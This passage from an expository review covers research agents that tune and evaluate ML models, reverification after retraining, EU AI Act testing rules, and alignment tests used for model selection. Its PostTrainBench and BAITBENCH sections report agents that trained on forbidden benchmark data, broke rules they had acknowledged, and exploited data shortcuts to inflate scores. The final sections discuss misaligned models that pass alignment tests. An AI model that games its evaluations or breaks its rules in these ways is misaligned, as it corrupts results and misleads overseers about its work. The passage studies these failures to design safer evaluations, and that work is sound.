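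A loop that keeps every edit that improves the score, however slightly, will also keep some that improved it by chance. If none of the 700 edits had an effect and the scores varied only by chance, about six edits would still have set a new best. A lucky score also becomes the one later edits must beat, so the loop may reject a real improvement. Karpathy's check on a larger model is therefore better evidence than the number of changes the agent found. But the check covered the 20 changes as a group, so some may do nothing.

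Some critics told Karpathy that he had only rediscovered AutoML. He replied that older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. His argument is about what an agent could find, and it takes experiments to show whether agents do find better models than a good search algorithm.

### Agents against classical search

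Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, used autoresearch to compare nine methods: four classical ones (random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES), four that relied on a language model, and one hybrid. Software extracted 14 hyper-parameters from Karpathy's training file, including network depth, batch size and several learning rates, and people set a range for each. Eight methods searched those ranges. In the remaining method, an agent edited the code freely, as in the original autoresearch.

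Each method had 24 hours of training time, split into five-minute runs, and the team ran every search with three random seeds. The starting configuration scored about 0.991. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the best scores across the three seeds.

| Method | Language model | Best validation score | Runs that exhausted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
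| Hybrid | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent editing code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Language model as surrogate | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
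| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Within the fixed search space, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES all beat the methods that relied on a language model alone. One reason was that TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid networks too large for the GPU's memory, which crash and waste a trial. The language model that served as a surrogate ran out of memory in nearly half of its trials, even though its prompt included the earlier crashes. The agent choosing the 14 settings hardly ever crashed, but it stayed so close to the starting configuration that it barely improved on it.

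These fixed-space results come mostly from small open models. Ferreira and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only as code editors and in the hybrid, so the experiment doesn't show how well a frontier model would choose the 14 settings.

Code editing with Claude Opus 4.6 came so close to TPE that the result is better called a tie. With three seeds each, the difference of 0.0002 is only about a tenth of its standard error, although Ferreira and colleagues describe code editing as falling short.

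The hybrid, called Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. In every trial, CMA-ES proposes a configuration drawn from its cloud. In 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal along with the centre, size and shape of the cloud, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. It can keep the proposal but nearly always replaces it. CMA-ES updates the cloud from every result, including those from configurations the language model chose.

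In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and layers that use long stretches of earlier text. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and shortened the stretches, which reduces memory use. This gave the search a new best score. CMA-ES works only with numbers, so it can't take such things into account in advance. But giving the language model too much control made the results worse. When Qwen3.5 proposed 80% of the configurations, the average score was 0.9902, much worse than with CMA-ES alone.

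With Claude Opus 4.6, the hybrid beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. With Qwen3.5, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The differences among the leading methods are small in practical terms, since TPE lowered the starting score by 1.4% and the best hybrid lowered it by 1.7%.

All of these numbers are validation scores that the searches were trying to improve, and Ferreira and colleagues report no results on a separate test set. The best of about 300 noisy runs will look somewhat better than it is, whichever method found it, so much of this bias may cancel out when the methods are ranked. It may not cancel out completely for code editing, because code editing can produce a far wider range of models than a search over 14 settings.

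The language models also date from early 2026, and their developers have released much stronger ones since. Replacing Qwen3.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 brought code editing level with TPE, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Qwen3.5. A newer model might well beat TPE, but this comparison can't show whether one would.

### Do agents do more than tune?

If an agent only adjusts learning rates, a classical search can do the same job with less compute. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, which two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The agents chose from many network components and settings. Differences in architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and differences in hyper-parameters for 6%. Li concludes that the agents were searching for architectures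 rather than just tuning hyper-parameters.

The 94% figure depends heavily on which architectures were available. They included networks pretrained on still images, which did much worse than one pretrained on video. Any search that tried both kinds would find large differences between architectures. Random search also got its best results with the video network.

The scores are a weak basis for a comparison too. The agents compared thousands of models on just 150 validation videos, a tenth of the data set. Li's figures also conflict. The best average precision in the list of top models is 0.9245, where 1 is perfect, but in the comparison with random search, the agents reach 0.985 after only 50 experiments and random search reaches 0.965. Until that conflict is resolved, it isn't safe to draw a conclusion from the gap between the agents and random search.

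### Results on data the agents never saw

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, checked their results on a test set, which the comparison with classical search did not do. They ran autoresearch and five other agents on 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and had 100 experiments per run. The benchmark software edited the code, ran the experiments and showed the agents only validation scores. At the end, it took the version with the best validation score and evaluated it once on a hidden test set.

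An accuracy gain from 70% to 80% counts as 0.10 in these results. Autoresearch improved the test score by 0.192 on average. The best of the six agents, The AI Scientist v2, is much more elaborate but did almost the same, with 0.193. Autoresearch's validation and test improvements differed by about 0.033 on average, so most of its validation gains carried over to the test data. Its average improvement is slightly inflated because runs that ended below the baseline counted as zero.

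The averages combine results that differ widely between tasks. Autoresearch ranked first of seven agents on tasks where many small edits helped, and sixth on tasks where few did. Its keep-or-revert rule discards any edit that doesn't help immediately, including edits that would only help later. Zou and colleagues built the seventh agent to fix this. It starts like autoresearch, then explores several versions in parallel when progress stops. Its average improvement was 0.208.

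The agents' gains on hidden test data are consistent with Bertran and colleagues' compression experiments, in which short summaries preserved most of what an agent had found. But Zou and colleagues did not compare the agents with TPE or any other classical search method, so it is still unclear whether agents beat those methods on unseen data.

### Hidden evaluation in AIRA2

Zou and colleagues controlled the evaluation for every agent, so they could not measure what happens without that control. A team at Meta measured this in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). In their system, eight agents work at once, each with its own GPU. A central program keeps all the solutions they produce and gives each free agent one of the better solutions to improve, or two to combine.

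Earlier research agents often did worse on test data the longer they searched. Researchers had blamed overfitting to the validation data. Those agents usually split the data themselves, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own results. AIRA2 takes all of this out of their hands:

1. Before the search, the central program divides the labelled data at random. The agents get 80% for training, with labels.
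2. Another 10% is for guiding the search. The program scores every solution on it outside the agent's workspace, and the agent sees the score but not the labels.
3. The last 10% is for choosing the final solution after the search ends. Its scores play no part in the search.

For the image classifier, whose 2,000 test images stay aside, this would divide the other 8,000 into 6,400, 800 and 800.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle competitions, with and without this evaluation, using Gemini 3.0 Pro in both cases. The table shows the average percentage of entries that AIRA2's final solution would have beaten.

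| Hours of search | Agents split and score the data | Fixed split, hidden labels, outside scoring | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 | 19.7 |

These gains come from the scores in the paper's main results table. The paper's text gives smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. Either way, the benefit is several times the standard error of a single score, which is about 4 points. It is also probably an underestimate, since AIRA2 gave up a fifth of its training data to get it.

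Without the fixed evaluation, two more days of searching brought no improvement, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute to noise. If every agent makes its own split, a mediocre solution can score highly on an easy validation set, and later agents then spend their time building on it. Faulty scoring code can do even more damage. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores on any split, and progress stopped because no later solution could beat them.

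To check whether the agents were fitting the peculiarities of the data that guided the search, the team chose final solutions either by their scores on those data or by their scores on the untouched 10%. Solutions chosen by the first method kept improving on the test set as the search went on, when overfitting should have made them worse. Choosing by the untouched 10% gave almost the same results.

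That is good evidence against serious overfitting in a 72-hour search with hidden labels. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the older systems, because the fixed evaluation changed the split, the scoring code and the agents' access to labels all at once. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of uneven splits from the effects of bugs or of agents inflating their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing time.

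A better language model also helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system beat 81.5% of entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours.

### Agents that corrupt their own score

Noise can mislead an agent that follows every rule, but agents also break explicit rules. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do post-training, the phase that turns a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had a GPU and ten hours to improve one of four small language models on one of seven benchmarks. It could search the internet for data and use any training method. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data, changing the evaluation code or submitting a different model.

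The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Without further training, the models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the required format. Still, the agents improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%.

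Agents sometimes beat the developers on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, against 67% for the developer's version, which had to be good at many other things. This result needs some caution because Rank and colleagues found that the same agent had used evaluation data from that benchmark to train three of the four models. When they detect this in a run, the run is supposed to get the untrained model's score.

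A language model checked the code and data of each run for violations. Among the agents Rank and colleagues added in a later round of testing, it flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs. The checker can miss violations or raise false alarms, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The agents had often acknowledged the rules in their own notes. In one run, an agent wrote that it was not allowed to use a certain service to create training data, then used it about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. The highest-scoring agent also had the most flags, and they suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But high scores and violations don't have to go together, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no flags.

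Contamination is hard to measure when nobody knows what an agent would have scored without it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data sets with a known shortcut. In one data set, many rows come from the same source, such as a customer, and the same customers appear in the training data and the public test data. An agent can score well on the public test by looking up each customer's past results, but this doesn't work on a hidden test set with new customers. Each data set for predicting numbers also contains a real pattern, so an agent can make useful predictions without the shortcut.

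Across seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments at all, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Half the runs included a rule against leakage and similar shortcuts, which lowered the average rate by 6.2 points, to 54.0%. Asking agents to comment on the validity of each experiment made no difference.

Some of this behaviour would be ordinary in AutoML. A classical search would also favour a model that looked up past customers, because its score wouldn't penalise this, and people would blame a badly chosen split rather than call it cheating. In runs without the extra rule, the agents had instructions to maximise the public score. Unlike a classical search, though, most of the agents showed signs of recognising the problem. Six of the seven mentioned the shortcut or questioned the method in the records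 of at least 88% of their runs judged as reward hacking.

Prasad and colleagues also included a data set with coin-flip labels. The judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of the runs on that data set, though they disagreed about these runs more often than about the others.

Cheating could also spread between agents that share their work. If every agent builds on the others' best-scoring solutions, one inflated score could lead the rest to copy the solution that produced it.

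### Making an agent's search auditable

If written rules don't reliably work, the alternatives are to put the evaluation out of the agent's reach and to record everything the agent does. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts autoresearch in this way. The protocol uses four files:

- written instructions, with the aim, the rules and the number of experiments allowed
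- one script that the agent may edit
- an evaluator that the agent may not edit, which fixes the data and the score
- a log of every version tried, its score, and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash

A program can check whether the agent changed anything other than the script. After the search, the researcher scores the chosen script once on holdout data that were never in the agent's workspace.

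Shin tried this on the problem of combining 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth into one forecast. The simple average is hard to beat. Three separate agent searches, with 661 experiments in total, used data up to the end of 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished. The table gives each method's error divided by the error of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

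| Method | Data used in the search | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Agent search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Agent search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters, from an earlier study | 0.954 | 0.974 |

All three searches seemed to succeed, but the third did worse than the simple average on later data. Its search score did not predict this, since it was better than the score of the first search, which still beat the average. The second search kept its lead, although its gain fell from 49% to 19%. With only 36 quarters of later data, even the two successes could be due to chance. Anyone who now picks the second method because it did best on the holdout needs newer data to measure its error fairly.

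Shin told the agent to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. All three searches eventually moved away from pure tuning. The protocol didn't prevent this, because no program checked whether the agent kept to tuning. The log, unlike the scores, shows at which experiment each search changed direction.

A complete log also records the counts needed for the statistical guarantees. Suppose an agent proposes 700 changes, learns only whether each one passed, and may keep at most 20. Applying *TAME*'s counting method gives a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points for accuracy on 10,000 test items, compared with 16 without the limit on acceptances. Autoresearch and Shin's protocol both show the agent exact scores during the search, so this margin doesn't apply to them and they need fresh data at the end.

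A language model's training text may already cover the fresh data used for a test. Shin notes that recent training text may include accounts of how the euro-area economy developed after 2016, even if the agent's files end that year. In forecasting, at least, the researcher can avoid this problem by waiting for figures published after the model's training ended.

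## What must be verified again after each change to a model?

Fresh data can give a fair estimate of how one trained model performs. But each time developers retrain with new images, a stronger penalty or another random seed, they get a different model. A test result or a proof applies to one set of parameters, so someone has to check the new model before relying on the old evidence.

### Evidence belongs to one set of parameters

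For example, a single neuron might output max(0, wx) for an input x between 0 and 1, with the requirement that the output never exceeds 1. If training gives w = 0.9, the output rises with x and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at x = 1. This proves that the neuron meets the requirement for every input in the range.

The developer then retrains the neuron on newer data, and w becomes 1.1.

| Input | Output with w = 0.9 | Output with w = 1.1 |
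|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

If the developer's tests use only the inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the new model passes all three but still breaks the requirement for every input above about 0.91, or 9% of the range. Three inputs drawn at random would miss this region about 75% of the time. The old proof is still correct, but it applies only to the model that was replaced.

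Parameters can also change without retraining. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Its running example is a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. The car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used in development, and this library stores the weights less precisely, so the team reruns the verification on the car's own hardware. For example, if a device could store the neuron's weight only as a multiple of 0.35, the weight of 0.9 used in the proof would become 1.05, and the output at x = 1 would be too high.

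How much a team has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What the old evidence still covers | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, training data or hyper-parameters | The old model only | All tests and proofs |
| New model definition | The old model only | All tests and proofs, and whether the proof software can handle the new structure |
| Weights rounded for a smaller device | The unrounded model | Tests and proofs for the rounded model, on that device |
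| New software library, same weights | Results with the old library | Whether both libraries give the same outputs |
| New camera or place of use, same weights | Proofs for inputs in the stated range | Whether the new inputs fall in that range, and accuracy on them |

Sometimes the requirements themselves need to be reviewed. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use revealed that it could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original safety analysis had not included this hazard, so no test covered it.

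### Retrying until a model passes

Repeating every test after each change creates another problem, because a bad model that keeps getting new chances will eventually pass. Suppose a model may fail on at most 0.1% of inputs. The developer tests it on 1,000 new items and accepts it only if it makes no mistakes. A model that fails on 0.2% of inputs should be rejected, but it passes with probability

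0.998^1,000 ≈ 13.5%.

Now suppose the developer retrains with ten different seeds, and all ten models fail on 0.2% of inputs. If each gets its own 1,000 test items, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.135)^10 ≈ 77%.

The developer would probably end up with a model that passed its test even though it fails twice as often as allowed. The test report would look the same whether the model was the first or the tenth tested, so a reader can't interpret the pass without knowing how many models failed before it.

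Using the same 1,000 items for all ten models can make this better or much worse. If the models all fail on the same inputs, they pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 13.5%. If they fail on entirely different inputs, that chance is about 77% again. Both figures assume that the developer fixed all ten models before seeing any results.

The situation is worse if the developer can see which test items the model got wrong and adds them to the training data. The next model may memorise them and pass the test, while failing on new inputs almost as often as before.

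### What a good score leaves open

Even one properly run test provides little information about rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 items, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a mistake, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The developer has to start this count again each time the model is retrained.

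The test items may also differ from the inputs the model will get in use. In the road-sign example, the images come from Germany, but the car will drive in the UK. The team removes signs that don't exist on British roads and adds artificial images of heavy rain because there are too few in the set. A good score on these added images is only indirect evidence of how well the model will perform in real rain.

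For the final check, Paterson and colleagues recommend data that deliberately include difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light, more often than they occur on the road. This makes the test better at finding dangerous weaknesses, but its score no longer estimates the generalisation error, which is the average error on the road. A team that also wants that estimate needs a second, representative sample.

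A third problem is underspecification, which means that several different models perform equally well on the available data. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity x, and a model estimates x as w₁ times the first reading plus w₂ times the second. If the sensors always agree in the training, validation and test data, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives perfect results on all three.

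The starting weights determine which pair the developer gets. The two readings are always equal, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same.

| | Starting weights | Final weights | Test error | Output when x = 1 and the second sensor reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Run 2 | −0.3 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

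The two models differ only in their random seed. Both are perfect until the second sensor breaks, and then one is much worse than the other. More test data from the same source would not reveal the difference, so the developer has to think of the broken sensor and test for it. Retraining with the same data and settings can therefore produce the same score but quite different behaviour.

Large networks leave even more room for this. In the road-sign example, the team trains many different candidates, and several meet all the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest choosing among them by the balance between missed signs and false alarms, and recording the reason for the choice. But the candidates may still differ in ways the requirements don't cover.

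### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs at once, including ones that no tester would think of. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, works through a small network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. The aim is to prove that the network always chooses the same class. It calculates, in order:

- p = a + b + 4 and q = 0.5a + 0.5b + 3
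- r = 2p + 3q and t = p − q
- the score of class 1, r − t − 14, and the score of class 2, 0.5r − 1.5t − 8

The predicted class is the one with the higher score. The four middle units also replace negative values with zero, but here their values are never negative.

The simplest method calculates each quantity's lowest and highest possible values from the ranges before it. A more careful method first writes each quantity in terms of a and b.

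| Quantity | Simple ranges | Ranges in terms of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| p | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| q | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| r | 17 to 24 | 17 to 24 |
| t | 0 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Class 1 score | 0 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Class 2 score | −4 to 4 | −1 to 1 |

With the simple ranges, the two scores overlap, so the method can't prove which is higher. The overlap comes from t = p − q, where the method combines the lowest p with the highest q, although p and q always rise together. The careful method accounts for this and shows that the class 1 score is at least 2 and the class 2 score at most 1, so class 1 always scores higher.

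A proof attempt can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement), or no answer. If there is no answer, the network may still be safe. When Urban adds another layer, one unit's value can be positive or negative, and the careful method fails too. A more precise method, DeepPoly, completes the proof by enclosing that unit's output between two straight lines.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that a verification method has to be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true of the program when it runs. In practice, some tools are sound only for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A proof is also only as useful as the property it establishes. For example, a proof can show that a network gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of an image, even if that answer is wrong.

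### Reusing a proof after a small change

If retraining changes only part of a network, the developer may be able to reuse part of the proof. In Urban's first example, the class 1 score exceeds the class 2 score by 2(a + b) + 3, which is at least 3. Suppose the developer retrains only the last layer, and the weight of r in the class 1 score drops from 1 to 0.9. Since r is still at most 24, the class 1 score falls by at most 2.4. Its lead is then at least 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so the developer does not need to redo the whole proof.

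If the weight drops to 0.8 instead, the score could fall by up to 4.8, so the old margin of 3 is no longer enough. The developer has to calculate again, and now there is a counterexample. When a and b are both 0, class 1 scores −1.4 and class 2 scores −1, so class 2 wins.

The ranges for p, q, r and t remain valid in both cases because those parts of the network did not change. When the developer trains a new network from random weights, they can reuse the requirement and the proof software but none of these numbers.

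### Using counterexamples to choose the next model

A counterexample is more useful than a low score because it shows where the model fails. For the neuron with w = 1.1, the counterexample is x = 1. The developer can add training examples near that point, or add a penalty to the loss whenever w is above 1. If retraining gives w = 0.98, the same short argument proves the new model safe.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, recommend using counterexamples in this way to guide both data collection and training. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, automated parts of this process with an early toolkit from Berkeley, which varied simulated traffic scenes until a self-driving car broke a written safety rule. In one scene, the car had to change lanes before some traffic cones. Its neural network mistook an orange car in the background for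 the cones, so it began the lane change too early and crashed.

The toolkit can also collect the scenes that a network gets wrong, look for what they have in common, and generate more like them for training. Dreossi and colleagues report that retraining on such images made an object detector more accurate. The developer then needs to search again to check whether the problem is gone.

The same search can choose hyper-parameters. Dreossi and colleagues searched for combinations of training algorithm and amount of training that produced a working controller for a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. An AutoML tool could similarly reject any configuration whose trained model breaks a safety rule, then pick the one with the lowest validation error from the rest.

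These searches use simulation, so they can find failures but can't prove that there are none. In another test, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied the starting position and the pole's length and mass. The network failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations. Even if it had passed all 1,000, it could still have failed at settings that weren't tried.

If nine models fail and the developer proves that the tenth is safe for a whole range of inputs, the earlier failures don't weaken the proof, because unlike a test result, it doesn't depend on which test items happened to come up. But if the developer counts the validation images that have a proof covering the inputs around them, and keeps the model with the highest count, that count has the usual selection bias of a score on held-out data.

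### How large a network can be

Proofs become difficult as networks grow. Each unit that replaces negative values with zero is either on or off for a given input. A network with 10 such units has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and one with 50 has up to about a million billion. Bounds like those in Urban's example avoid checking every combination, but they get looser with each layer, until the ranges overlap and the method gives no answer.

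Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these techniques, though still being improved, could not yet handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications. They recommend using formal verification alongside testing, for the cases and types of model where it works.

The properties that are easiest to prove are often not the ones that matter most. A typical proof shows that changing each pixel by a tiny amount doesn't change the label. Ashmore and colleagues point out that, for a car, robustness to different weather matters more than robustness to a change in contrast. Paterson and colleagues therefore describe DeepCert, a tool that models fog as a single quantity and finds how thick it can get before the detector mislabels an image in the verification set. The result is easier to compare with the weather the car will drive in, but it applies only to those images and to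 fog as the tool models it.

### What standards and laws require

Most developers of large networks therefore still depend on tests, so the rules for running them matter. AMLAS separates the data into three sets. Developers use the development data for training and validation and the internal test data to compare candidates for release, but they do not see the verification data. A model is tested on the verification data only when the development team considers it ready. The team also logs its decisions about structure, training method and hyper-parameters, with the reasons for each. The deployment checks are repeated with every update.

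This separation is hard to maintain after a failure. Ashmore and colleagues say that a failed verification should give the team enough information to fix the cause, but a team with that information needs new verification data for the next attempt.

Aviation has the strictest verification tradition, though it developed around conventional software. Urban and Miné explain that the DO-178C standard for aircraft software accepts formal proofs as evidence. A proof about the source code doesn't automatically apply to the compiled program that runs on the aircraft, so the compiler needs certification too. Converting a trained network to run on a car's computer raises the same issue.

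For road vehicles, Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with ISO 21448, a standard on whether a vehicle's intended functions are safe, because a model that meets its own requirements can still be part of an unsafe car. In medicine, they note that regulations already require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for some devices. In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, including that training and test data should be independent.

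The EU's AI Act makes part of this law for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The European Commission's text distinguishes validation data from testing data. It allows the validation set to be part of the training set, split off once or repeatedly, which covers cross-validation. Its definition of testing data calls for an independent evaluation but doesn't limit how often a developer may use the data.

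"Independent" here doesn't have to mean an outside tester. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, companies check their own compliance, without an outside body, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, apart from biometrics. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires them to keep a description of the test data and procedures, along with test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A strict reading of "all test reports" would include the failures, but the annex doesn't mention discarded models or require a count of them.

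Under the Act, retraining requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, is broader and covers changes that *may* affect compliance. The difference matters for a retrained network because nobody knows whether its compliance has changed until someone tests it. Systems that keep learning in use don't need a new assessment for changes that the company described in advance and had assessed at the start.

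The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, shows that it did not change the definitions of training, validation and testing data or the rule on substantial modifications. Smaller companies may now provide the technical documentation in simplified form. The main change is the timing. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the listed high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

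A draft EU rule for medicine factories, known as Annex 22, goes further on repeated testing. According to the trade publication Pharma Now, it bans the use of test data in development and requires access controls and an audit trail. People who have seen the test data may not help train the same model unless a second person works alongside them. Companies must also record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times, so an inspector could tell whether a result came from the first test or a later one. The wording may still change. In meeting notes from February, the European Medicines Agency counted about 1,300 public comments on the draft and expected the final version by the end of the year (EMA (2026)).

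## What happens when the test measures safe behaviour?

Even a complete record of tests is useful only if the tests measure the right thing. Besides accuracy, developers of language models want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning it does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. They can't observe this directly, so they use proxies, such as how often the model lies in staged conversations. A misaligned model can pass such a test, and how often that happens depends on how developers use the test.

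### Training on a test or choosing with it

Suppose a developer has conversations that tempt a model to lie. The developer could use them as a training signal by adding a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) + μ · (rate of lying in the test conversations)

Training then changes the weights in whatever way lowers that rate. The model may become more honest, or it may only learn to recognise this kind of conversation. The developer could instead leave the test out of training and use it to accept or reject the finished model. If the model fails, the developer trains another by a different method.

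According to a 2025 argument, a test can stay informative when used in the second way even if training on it would make it worthless. One illustration is a donor who wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If the donor stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first person who succeeds probably speaks French. If the donor puts the sentence on a poster and offers the prize to anyone who can translate it, people who speak no French will look up the answer.

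The argument assumes that 10% of the developer's training ideas produce aligned models, and that the test gives the right verdict on 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models from randomly chosen ideas, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. By Bayes' rule,

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 · 0.9) / (0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%.

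Now suppose the developer trains on the test, and a small change in the weights is enough to make any failing misaligned model pass while staying misaligned. Training will probably make that change. If all 1,000 models pass and the same 100 are aligned, passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%.

With the test kept out of training, 18% of models pass, so the developer trains between five and six models on average to get one that passes. If each new model is a fresh random draw, the accepted model has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failed before it. Retrying did more harm in the ten-seed example because all ten models were bad, so any pass was a mistake.

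### Weaker tests and second tests

These numbers may be too optimistic. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. The argument includes this caveat and is meant to rebut the narrower view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop development or train against the detector.

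More tests can help if their errors are independent. Passing a second test that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of alignment by nine again, from 1:1 to 9:1, so a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. Only 9% of models pass both, so the developer has to train about 11 on average to find one. In the pessimistic case, a model would have to pass seven independent tests to bring its chance of being aligned above half.

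The table counts the models that pass out of 1,000, of which 100 are aligned at the start.

| Use of the tests | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, accept or reject | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two independent tests | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two tests, with half of the misaligned models that fool the first also fooling the second | 81 | 45 | 64% |
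| Two tests that make identical mistakes | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| One test, with half of the failed models patched to pass | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Training on the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |

### Where the premises can fail

Two tests may make the same errors because the same language model judges both, or because a misaligned model recognises both as tests. The second test then adds little to the first, even if it is 90% accurate on its own.

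The calculation also requires that earlier failures don't change the list of ideas, but when a model fails, developers usually look at what went wrong and add training examples to fix it. In the table's fifth row, these patches make half of the failed models pass without making any of them aligned. A patch that fixed the cause would improve the odds instead, but developers can't tell the two kinds apart from the test result. Patching in this way is a form of adaptive reuse, with the added danger that fresh test conversations of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

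Ideas from the same research community may also succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that alignment is easy, with 20% of ideas working, or hard, with none working. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and if the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes the hard case more likely, so if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only about a 19% chance of being aligned.

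The test's error rates are also unknown. Developers can estimate them by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many the test detects. If it detects 18 of 20, the true detection rate could be from about 68% to 99%. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that a passing model is aligned would then be between 24% and 89%. Models that become misaligned by accident may also be harder to detect than models misaligned on purpose.

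### Which tests belong in training

Other researchers replied that keeping every test out of training is not always best, because training on a proxy can also increase the share of aligned models. The general formula is

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned),

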